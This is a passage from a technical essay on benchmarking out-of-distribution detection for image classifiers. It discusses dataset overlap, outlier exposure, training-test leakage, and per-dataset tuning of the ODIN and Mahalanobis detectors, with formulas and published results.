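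The argument for far pairs is that nobody can dispute the labels. A classifier that is sure a house number is a frog has made an error no user would excuse. Such failures are also common enough to need testing. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, MSP on a CIFAR-100 classifier scored 0.781 on SVHN but only 0.480 on Gaussian noise, which is slightly worse than guessing. The Mahalanobis detector scored perfectly on the noise. Far datasets are therefore not always easy to detect, and a detector that has passed a near test may still fail on inputs that are obviously out of distribution to a person.

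Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found the same thing with larger images. They made "unit tests", simple synthetic images of the kind a broken camera might produce. Many detectors failed on them, particularly those that did well on natural photographs.

I expect most readers to conclude that a benchmark needs both near and far datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports the two groups separately, which matters because its CIFAR benchmarks have two near datasets and four far ones. A plain average over all six would give the far group two-thirds of the weight.

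### From small images to larger ones

All four datasets in this protocol have tiny images, and Zhang and colleagues consider results on ImageNet clearly more important. There is good evidence that conclusions from small images may not carry over to larger ones. Hsu and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on eight outlier datasets each, and the Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than MSP in 15 of 16 cases. On DomainNet, where the classifier saw images of 224 by 224 pixels, it had a lower AUROC than MSP in six of nine cases. On photographs of unseen classes, its AUROC was 0.536, against 0.751 for MSP. The network and the number of classes also changed, so image size may not explain the whole difference, but the CIFAR results would still have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for DomainNet.

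However, the first problem returns in a worse form with larger images. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the outlier datasets commonly used for ImageNet classifiers, looking for objects from the thousand ImageNet classes. They set unclear cases aside.

| Outlier dataset | Images that show an ImageNet class | AUROC ceiling by the formula above |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
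| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

Some of the overlap between Places and ImageNet is in the labels. Places has a class called hayfield, and ImageNet has one called hay. The rest comes from objects the label doesn't mention, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky". ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a photograph of almost anything is likely to contain one of them.

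This kind of overlap especially penalises good classifiers. One picture of a flying fox has oranges in the background. A strong model recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted its confidence as a mistake. A weaker model missed them and predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark rewarded its low confidence. Removing the overlapping images also widened the gaps between detectors. On Species, it lowered the false positive rate by 25.6% for MSP and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis detector.

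Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that people had to check the images by hand, because a program that could filter difficult outliers would already have solved the benchmark's problem. They inspected every image in their replacement dataset, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They displayed a model's top five predictions beside each image to help them remember the thousand class names.

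*OpenOOD v1.5* uses NINCO as one of its two near outlier datasets for ImageNet. The other is a 980-category version of SSB-hard, and the audit found ImageNet classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images. Zhang and colleagues assign ImageNet outlier datasets to the near group by how badly detectors do on them, so some of the measured difficulty of SSB-hard may come from images that a good detector should accept.

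## Deciding what the classifier may see during training

After pairing the datasets, the experimenter has to decide which images from outside the in-distribution dataset the classifier may train on. If it trains on none, the benchmark measures whether learning to label CIFAR-10 is enough to make a network less confident about other images. If it trains on a separate collection of photographs, the benchmark measures whether a network can learn from some outliers to recognise different ones. If it trains on images from the out-of-distribution test dataset, the benchmark mostly measures whether the network can tell two known datasets apart, which is ordinary classification.

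### The confidence loss

The same training formula can serve at each of these levels of access. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a second term to the usual objective and called the result the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim\text{out}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U\,\Vert\,p(x')\bigr)\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(U\Vert p)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}.$$

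The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class on in-distribution images. The second, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the probabilities on a training outlier are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class $1/K$. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, a confidence of 0.91 gives a divergence of 1.85, and a confidence of 0.19 gives 0.03. Minimising the sum therefore pushes the network towards high confidence on in-distribution images and nearly uniform probabilities on training outliers.

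The formula doesn't specify where the outliers come from, and no sample could cover every possible image. Lee and colleagues argued for outliers close to the in-distribution data, using a two-dimensional example. They drew two classes of points inside a square 100 units wide and trained a small network with 100 outliers. When the outliers came from the whole square, the network stayed overconfident in regions near the two classes. When all 100 came from a smaller square 40 units wide, the network had high confidence only on the two classes and low confidence everywhere else, including the outer region, which contained no training outliers.

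### Outliers generated from the in-distribution dataset

Lee and colleagues generated such outliers with a modified generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of collecting them. In an ordinary GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

The modification also trains the generator to produce images for which the classifier's probabilities are nearly uniform. This objective penalizes images typical of one class, while the discriminator penalizes images that look nothing like the dataset, so the generator should settle on images at the edge of the in-distribution dataset. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to give nearly uniform probabilities for the generator's current images. None of the losses use real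 images from outside the in-distribution dataset.

In the original experiments, with MSP as the detector, this reduced the share of LSUN scene photographs that the classifier accepted (FPR95) from 0.537 to 0.011 for the SVHN classifier and from 0.860 to 0.609 for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

The classifier learned from generated images that needed no outside data, but outliers still affected its training indirectly. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate from grids that allow 126 combinations.

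Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, reran the method without tuning it on the test datasets. They used the published code with its default settings and tested a single network on every outlier dataset. The average AUROC of MSP rose only from 0.881 to 0.896 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.693 for CIFAR-100. The network and the test datasets also differed from the original ones, so the lack of tuning may not fully explain why the gains were smaller. Still, the original results are weak evidence of how well generated outliers work under a protocol that bars such tuning.

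### Photographs from a separate collection

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed real photographs instead, under the name outlier exposure. Their general objective is the original training loss plus $\lambda$ times a loss on training outliers. For a classifier scored by MSP, the second loss is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the classifier's probabilities, which is the same thing as the divergence above plus a constant:

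$$H(U;p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K\log p_k=\mathrm{KL}(U\Vert p)+\log K .$$

A constant has no effect on training, so outlier exposure for classifiers is the confidence loss applied to different images. The source of those images was mainly what was new. For the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, it was Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR sets. Hendrycks and colleagues took a normally trained network and trained it for ten more passes with $\lambda=0.5$. They had chosen this value using noise and distorted in-distribution images, and they used it for every vision test. The table gives the AUROC of MSP before and after the extra training.

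| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier, before | After | CIFAR-100 classifier, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.918 | 0.984 | 0.714 | 0.869 |
| LSUN | 0.891 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.834 |
| Places365 | 0.878 | 0.962 | 0.742 | 0.865 |
| Textures | 0.884 | 0.977 | 0.738 | 0.848 |
| The other CIFAR set | 0.879 | 0.933 | 0.754 | 0.757 |

Training with outliers greatly improves detection of images such as house numbers, even though the training outliers are mostly photographs of other things. Adding the outliers at the end of training barely affected accuracy, raising the CIFAR-10 error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. Including them from the start lowered the error rate to 4.26% and improved detection further. However, exposure to a huge collection of photographs barely helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images.

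The variety of training outliers seems to matter more than their quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 classes as training outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 classes to 30 raised the average area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of detection performance, from 0.785 to 0.851. Going from 30 to 50 added only 0.002. Cutting Tiny Images down to 50,000 pictures reduced detection performance very little. Adding noise to in-distribution images did not produce useful outliers, although Hein and colleagues had more success with blurred noise.

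This is in tension with the argument for outliers close to the in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues did find that closeness can help, especially in their text experiments, where a network otherwise learned to recognize the training outliers by superficial cues. However, when they gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network, detection improved on the hardest test images but got slightly worse on noise. Evidently, a classifier can learn to distinguish similar photographs from the in-distribution data and still be too confident about images that aren't photographs.

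### Keeping training and test outliers apart

Outlier exposure requires the training outliers to be disjoint from the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues applied this rule by removing every image from Tiny Images that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. This stops the classifier from training on test images, but not on other images of the same classes. For example, CIFAR-100 has a camel class, and removing its images from Tiny Images leaves any other camel images there. A CIFAR-10 classifier may therefore have been trained to give low-confidence predictions on camels before it is tested on CIFAR-100.

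Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to categories instead of images. The first version of their suite, OpenOOD, broke this rule because a classifier could learn from examples to give low confidence to a category, such as bottles, and then be tested on new pictures of bottles.

Version 1.5 has a new set of training outliers called TIN-597. It consists of the thousand ImageNet classes minus two groups. The first is the 200 classes that make up Tiny ImageNet (TIN), one of the test outlier datasets. The second is 203 other classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, identified with the WordNet dictionary. None of the 597 classes that remain appears among the test outliers. In the ImageNet-200 benchmark, 200 ImageNet classes form the in-distribution dataset and the other 800 serve as training outliers.

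The table shows the AUROC of outlier exposure under the repaired rule, averaged over three training runs. MSP is the baseline with ordinary training, and Generalized ODIN (Hsu et al.) changes the training but uses no outliers.

| In-distribution dataset | Near outliers, MSP | Near, outlier exposure | Far outliers, MSP | Far, outlier exposure | Far, Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.955 |
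| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 | 0.923 |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure detects near outliers better than any other method in the suite, but a method trained without outliers beats it on far ones. Outlier exposure also does better on near outliers than on far ones, even though near outliers are supposed to be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers, TIN-597, resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near datasets, and look quite different from the digits and textures in the far datasets. They conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers are similar to the training ones.

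That conclusion is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where exposure raised the far AUROC by 0.053, to a level close to the best methods. It fits ImageNet-200 better, where exposure made far detection slightly worse than the baseline. Training on outliers doesn't always improve near detection either. Three other methods in the suite trained on TIN-597 and reached near AUROCs of 0.771, 0.780 and 0.810 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.803 for MSP, which used no outliers.

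The gain in the near average for CIFAR-100 may also come almost entirely from Tiny ImageNet, one of the two datasets in that average. The other is CIFAR-10, where AUROC rose by only 0.003 in the original outlier exposure experiments. If TIN-597 helped as little there, a gain of 0.080 in the average would mean a gain of about 0.16 on Tiny ImageNet. The classifier could learn to recognise the source of the images, because the training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet test images are both shrunken ImageNet photographs, even if they share no category.

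Results in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) suggest how much it can help to take training and test outliers from the same source. The paper compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with outlier exposure on either Tiny Images or OpenImages, another large set of photographs. With ordinary training, the classifiers accepted 60% to 63% of CIFAR-100 images (FPR95). Exposure to OpenImages lowered this to 54%, while exposure to Tiny Images, where CIFAR-100 comes from, lowered it to 26%. When the test outliers were OpenImages photographs, the classifiers accepted 3% after training on OpenImages and 27% after training on Tiny Images.

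Tiny Images is also a good collection of training outliers, as the fall to 27% on OpenImages shows, so its advantage on CIFAR-100 may not come entirely from the shared source. The shared source didn't help in the opposite direction, where a CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 82% of CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 80% after exposure to Tiny Images. Even so, if a classifier had trained on Tiny Images, I would not treat its result for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as evidence that it detects unfamiliar images.

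### Training on one of the test datasets

Hein and colleagues, whose protocol bars training on a test dataset, wrote that Lee and colleagues had trained on one. This is true, but only of some of the experiments in Lee and colleagues' paper.

In the main experiments with real outliers, Lee and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN training images as outliers, and their SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 training images. They tested each classifier on the same outlier dataset ("seen") and on others ("unseen"). The classifiers trained with generated outliers used neither dataset as a source of outliers, though the tuning described above still applied. The table gives the share of outliers accepted (FPR95), with MSP as the detector.

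| Classifier | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Real training outliers | Generated training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (seen) | 0.526 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 0.510 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 0.537 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (seen) | 0.863 | 0.002 | 0.746 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.650 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.609 |

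Training the CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN almost eliminated its errors on SVHN but slightly increased them on the two photographic datasets. If SVHN had been the only test dataset, this would have looked like a solution to the whole problem. Training on generated outliers worked far worse on SVHN but better on all the other test datasets.

The rule against training on a test dataset can exclude a method that does generalise, such as the one used for the SVHN classifier. This classifier's training outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, and it learned to reject other photographs just as well. It also rejected all the Gaussian noise in the test. Only the "seen" result is compromised here, and the other results are still informative about unfamiliar datasets. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in these experiments was only 80% accurate, so stronger networks may not improve by the same amounts.

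Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the SVHN experiment with a CIFAR-10 classifier of about 95% accuracy. They compared two ways to use the training outliers. The first is outlier exposure, with confidence as the score. The second adds a separate output to the network, trained to distinguish in-distribution images from training outliers, and uses that output as the score. The table shows AUROC, with exposure to Tiny Images in the last column for contrast.

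| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure on SVHN | Separate output trained on SVHN | Outlier exposure on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.883 | 0.552 | 0.948 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.995 |
| OpenImages | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.486 | 0.909 |
| CelebA faces | 0.794 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.997 |
| Uniform noise | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.386 | 0.995 |
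| Smooth noise | 0.783 | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.996 |

(The rows for ordinary training in the paper's SVHN tables sit under the wrong column headings. The values here come from its Tiny Images tables, which report the same classifier.)

Outlier exposure on SVHN gave a perfect score on SVHN and hardly changed the results on CIFAR-100, LSUN or OpenImages. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC likewise rose from 0.714 to 1.000 on SVHN but stayed at 0.753–0.754 on CIFAR-10. The separate output was much worse, scoring below chance on three of the datasets.

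A result that Bitterwolf and colleagues prove about the confidence loss explains the difference between the two. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an image is in-distribution and not a training outlier, and let $r_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ given that it is in-distribution. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, the loss leads to the probabilities

$$p_k(x)=q(x)\,r_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K},\qquad \max_k p_k(x)=\frac1K+q(x)\Bigl(\max_k r_k(x)-\frac1K\Bigr).$$

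Suppose there are ten classes and the training outliers are SVHN images. A house number has a $q$ of perhaps 0.01, so even if the best class has $r=0.9$, the confidence is only 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.108. A photograph of a camel looks nothing like a house number, so its $q$ may be 0.99. With the same $r$, its confidence is 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.892. This is almost what it would have been without training outliers, so the AUROC stays the same.

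The separate output estimates only $q$, so its score has no other signal to draw on. It learned what amounts to recognising house numbers, and its scores can rank two kinds of photograph in either order. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an eleventh class for outliers and trained that class on SVHN images. The AUROC was 0.998 on SVHN but 0.052 on Tiny ImageNet, which means that the detector rated a random Tiny ImageNet photograph as more in-distribution than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 95% of the time.

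### Learning from unlabelled test images

A method can also train on test outliers without knowing which images they are, as the hospital system of Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang does with its week of unlabelled X-rays. A short calculation shows that withholding the labels need not make this a much weaker form of access.

Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of in-distribution images and outliers, and suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of the batch are outliers. A network that learns to distinguish the original training images from the batch is comparing $p_{\text{in}}$ with a mixture, and the ratio it needs to estimate is

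$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}=\frac{1}{(1-\pi)+\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

For any $\pi$ above zero, this ratio falls whenever $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ rises, so it ranks images in the same order as a detector that uses the exact densities. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on this order, so with unlimited data the missing labels would not worsen either metric. But real batches are finite. If 1% of a thousand X-rays show the new disease, the network has ten examples to learn from, mixed in with 990 others.

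The setting is legitimate when the system receives images in batches and can retrain before anyone acts on its labels. The hospital meets this condition if it can accept a week's delay, but a car's camera system does not, because it has to react to the first strange object it meets. The next batch must also contain the same kind of outlier, because adapting to one new disease does not specifically prepare a network for another. A benchmark can include such methods if it ranks them separately from methods that judge each image by itself, and reports the batch size and the share of outliers.

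### Networks that have already seen the outliers

Many experimenters start from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, which may include the test outliers. For example, someone might take a network pretrained on ImageNet, retrain it on CIFAR-10 and test it on Tiny ImageNet. Every Tiny ImageNet class is also an ImageNet class, so the network has already learned from labelled examples of all the supposedly unfamiliar classes before the CIFAR-10 training begins. The experimenter could still truthfully report that the CIFAR-10 training used no outliers.

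Pretraining also exposes the network to the images but, unlike the confidence loss, doesn't mark them as outliers. The network learns internal features that separate these objects from others. A detector based on distances between features could benefit from that a good deal, but it isn't clear how much of the benefit would remain for objects missing from the pretraining data.

Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers on ImageNet with the same architecture. The first was trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervision. The second was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and can classify without further training. The third was DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, with a simple classifier fitted on top of its features. CLIP was much better than the supervised network on far outliers but gave mixed results on near ones. DINOv2 was better in every test and more accurate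 on the in-distribution images.

These results show that large pretrained networks are good detectors on this benchmark, but the reason is unclear because the networks were trained on more data of every kind and nobody removed the outlier categories from it. To isolate the effect of exposure to those categories, an experimenter would have to pretrain the same network twice on equal amounts of data, once with the categories and once without.

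Zhang and colleagues leave outlier exposure out of their full ImageNet benchmark, partly because it is hard to find training outliers that share no category with the test outliers. That objection applies at least as much to the data behind CLIP and DINOv2, but they explicitly make an exception for these models. The exception is reasonable if the purpose is to choose a detector for practical use, because most people will start from a pretrained network anyway. But it removes the main condition for testing whether a network recognises what it has never encountered, which is that the test outliers' categories are absent from its training data.

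### When a leak lowers the score

In the cases so far, contact with the test outliers has mostly made results look better. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a case where it made them look terrible. Balachandran audited a detector on scanned documents and found an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The benchmark treated memos as outliers, but memos were one of the network's training classes and were also in the detector's reference set of in-distribution documents.

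The detector measures how the network's internal features shift when parts of the network are switched off, then flags documents whose response lies far from those in the reference set. When that set includes memos, a memo's response lies close to it, so the detector scores the memo as familiar. The benchmark counted this correct score as an error. Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and the reference set, retrained the network and repeated the test.

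| AUROC on memos | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Audited detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear rule fitted with the correct labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

Whether a leak raises or lowers the AUROC depends on how the leaked images are used in training. The confidence loss trains the classifier to be undecided about them, so it gives them low confidence and the AUROC goes up. In the document benchmark, they were ordinary members of the in-distribution dataset, so the detector accepted them and the AUROC went down. The AUROC falls to about 0.5, or chance, if the leaked memos look as familiar as other training documents, and below 0.5 if they look more familiar because they lie closer to the centre of the reference set than the average document does.

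Balachandran based a test for this kind of leak on the last row of the table. A network trained on memos as a class has features that separate them perfectly from other documents, so a linear rule fitted with the correct labels reaches an AUROC of 1.000 while every ordinary detector does badly. He flags a leak when the linear rule's AUROC is near 1 and the best ordinary detector's is below 0.65. He checked the test by deliberately leaking classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four networks. It detected 18 of 20 leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

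An AUROC below chance does not by itself prove a leak, since generative models trained on CIFAR-10 score far below 0.5 on SVHN without any contamination. Leaks are easier to introduce when a benchmark holds out a class from a single dataset, because someone has to remember to delete that class everywhere, whereas outliers from a separate dataset don't enter the training data by default. Balachandran ran the test on 24 standard pairs of datasets, and it flagged one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. He attributes this result to the difficulty of the pair rather than a leak, which is plausible given that even outlier exposure helped little there.

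## Tuning the detector separately for each test dataset

Some detectors have settings that the experimenter must choose after the classifier is trained. MSP has none, but its two best-known alternatives, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, each have several. In the papers that introduced them, these settings were chosen separately for each test dataset, using images from that dataset. A published set of ODIN results therefore compares several detectors, each tuned to one kind of outlier, with a single MSP detector. Tuning this way raises the AUROC by 0.15 or more on some dataset pairs, changes nothing on others, and reverses some rankings.

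### How ODIN scores an image

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN as an addition to any trained classifier. It has three steps. The first divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Written in terms of the gaps between the logits, the probability of class $k$ is then

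$$S_k(x;T)=\Bigl[\,1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-\left(f_k(x)-f_l(x)\right)/T}\Bigr]^{-1} .$$

The second step works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$. It then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\bigr).$$

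The third step runs the classifier again on the altered image, at the same temperature, and takes the largest probability as the score. With $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, ODIN is the same as MSP.

Here is what the temperature does to two invented images, with a classifier that knows dogs, cats and trucks.

| Image | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | Largest probability at T = 1 | At T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
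| Photograph of a dog | 5, 4, −3 | 0.731 | 0.33433 |
| Outlier | 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 0.33378 |

At $T=1$ the classifier is more confident about the outlier, so MSP ranks the two images wrongly. At $T=1000$ the dog gets the higher score. Both scores are now barely above one third, so they are meaningless as probabilities and an MMC computed from them would be useless. This doesn't matter for AUROC and FPR95, which depend only on the order of the scores, and that order is now correct.

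Liang and colleagues explain the change with an approximation for large $T$. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the largest logit and the others, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. Then

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{K-\frac{K-1}{T}\bigl(U_1-\frac{U_2}{2T}\bigr)} .$$

The dog has gaps of 1 and 8, so $U_1$ is 4.5 and $U_2$ is 32.5. The outlier has two gaps of 2, so $U_1$ is 2 and $U_2$ is 4. In the networks that Liang and colleagues examined, in-distribution images tended to have a larger $U_1$, which raises their score. But among images with the same $U_1$, they tended to have a larger $U_2$, which lowers their score. This is probably because a real dog looks rather like a cat and nothing like a truck, so its gaps are uneven. A high temperature makes this penalty negligible. At $T=1000$, the term $U_2/2T$ is only 0.016 for the dog. Raising $T$ further makes almost no difference, and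 in their experiments the benefit had mostly levelled off by about $T=100$.

The pixel step raises the score of every image, including outliers, so it helps only if it raises the scores of in-distribution images more. To a first approximation, $\log S$ rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. If this sum is 1.0 for the dog and 0.2 for the outlier at $T=1000$, then a step of $\varepsilon=0.0014$ raises their log scores by 0.0014 and 0.0003, and the gap between them widens from 0.0017 to 0.0028. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, this step is about a third of one grey level in an 8-bit image, which is too small to see. If the step is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

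An experimenter can therefore set $T$ to 1000 and leave it there, but the theory gives no guidance on how to choose $\varepsilon$.

### How the Mahalanobis detector scores an image

The team behind the confidence loss proposed the Mahalanobis detector a year later. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, ignore the softmax and work with the network's internal features. Write $h(x)$ for the list of numbers that a layer produces for image $x$. The detector first computes the average of $h$ over the $N_k$ training images of each class, then one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

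$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\bigl(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\bigr)\bigl(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\bigr)^{\top}.$$

The score of a new image is minus its squared distance from the nearest class average, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction:

$$M(x)=-\min_k\,\bigl(h(x)-\hat\mu_k\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\hat\mu_k\bigr).$$

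Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class average is at the origin. An image at (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4 = 2.25. An image at (0, 1.5) is closer to the origin in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.25/0.25 = 9, because training images are rarely that far from the average in the second feature.

Lee and colleagues motivate the distance with a known result. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore follow such distributions. The result doesn't imply this converse, so the detector has to be justified by how well it works.

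So far the detector has used only in-distribution images. Two additions bring in outliers. The first is a pixel step like ODIN's, with its own $\varepsilon$, which moves the image towards the nearest class average. The second computes a score $M_\ell$ at each of several layers $\ell$ and takes the weighted sum $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. Lee and colleagues find the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by fitting a logistic regression to images labelled as in-distribution or outlier. In effect, they train a very small classifier to tell, say, CIFAR-10 from SVHN, using only a few distances as inputs.

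They report what each addition contributes for a ResNet, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN.

| Detector | Values chosen with SVHN images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 0.899 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer, no pixel step | None | 0.939 | 0.455 |
| ODIN | $T$, $\varepsilon$ | 0.967 | 0.135 |
| Mahalanobis, pixel step only | $\varepsilon$ | 0.983 | 0.077 |
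| Mahalanobis, several layers only | Layer weights | 0.984 | 0.086 |
| Mahalanobis, both | $\varepsilon$, layer weights | 0.991 | 0.036 |

The plain distance does worse than tuned ODIN by 0.028, and the full detector does better than tuned ODIN by 0.024. Each addition to the plain distance brings both a new technique and new information about SVHN, so we can't determine from these figures how much of the improvement comes from the techniques and how much from the information.

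### Which images set the values

The two original papers and a later comparison by Tajwar and colleagues all tuned separately for each pair, but they did not all use the same kind of images.

| Work | Values chosen | Images used for the choice | Did those images count in the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | $T$ from 10 values, $\varepsilon$ from 21 | 1,000 held out from each outlier dataset | No |
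| Lee and colleagues | $\varepsilon$ and layer weights | A separate set of 1,000 images for each pair | No |
| Tajwar and colleagues, tuned version | ODIN: $T$ from 4 values, $\varepsilon$ from 11. Mahalanobis: $\varepsilon$ only | All the test outliers | Yes |

Liang and colleagues picked the ODIN setting with the lowest FPR95 on the 1,000 held-out images and measured the result on the rest. Zhang and colleagues list the ODIN paper among those that tuned on test samples, which is too harsh, because the tuning images came from the test datasets but were not used for evaluation. As Hsu and colleagues point out, tuning this way gives the original method a separate value of $\varepsilon$ for each outlier dataset in the benchmark.

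Lee and colleagues also tuned the detectors without outliers, using adversarial images, which are in-distribution images with small changes designed to make the classifier err. Comparing the two methods gives some idea of how much tuning on outliers helped. The table shows AUROC for their ResNet classifiers.

| Classifier | Test outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on the test dataset | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on the test dataset | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
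|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.865 | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.720 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.758 | 0.856 | 0.819 | 0.982 | 0.823 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.976 |

With SVHN as the test outliers, ODIN comfortably beats MSP when tuned on SVHN images but loses to it when tuned on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector ranks first throughout, but on CIFAR-100 against LSUN, switching to adversarial images for tuning shrinks its lead over ODIN from 0.126 to 0.004.

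In the last row, ODIN has a lower AUROC than MSP even after tuning on the test dataset, although MSP is one of the settings the search could have selected. Its FPR95 is better, at 0.202 against 0.217. Something similar happens on most of the other pairs with an SVHN classifier. This would be expected if the search minimised FPR95, as Liang and colleagues' did, because tuning can only be relied on to improve the metric it uses.

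Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Hsu and colleagues compare the published results of the tuned detectors with their own versions, which use no outliers. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, their method, Generalized ODIN, reaches 0.959. That is higher than an untuned Mahalanobis detector (0.899) but lower than the tuned one (0.972), so which method wins depends on the protocol. But on the shrunken LSUN photographs, their untuned ODIN scores 0.930 and the tuned original only 0.855. Tuning is unlikely to have lowered the score that much. The two groups trained their own networks, and the difference between the networks seems to have mattered more than the tuning.

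### Fitting noise or knowing the dataset

A search over many settings can raise a score in two ways. It can pick a setting that happens to do well on these particular images, or one that suits this kind of image. The first effect is small on datasets of this size. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n$ images on each side, a standard approximation to the sampling error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n^2},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

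Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random in-distribution images both score higher than one random outlier, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random in-distribution image scores higher than two random outliers. For $A=0.85$, $Q_1$ is 0.739, $Q_2$ is 0.781 and $A^2$ is 0.7225. With 10,000 in-distribution images and 10,000 outliers, the sampling error is 0.0027.

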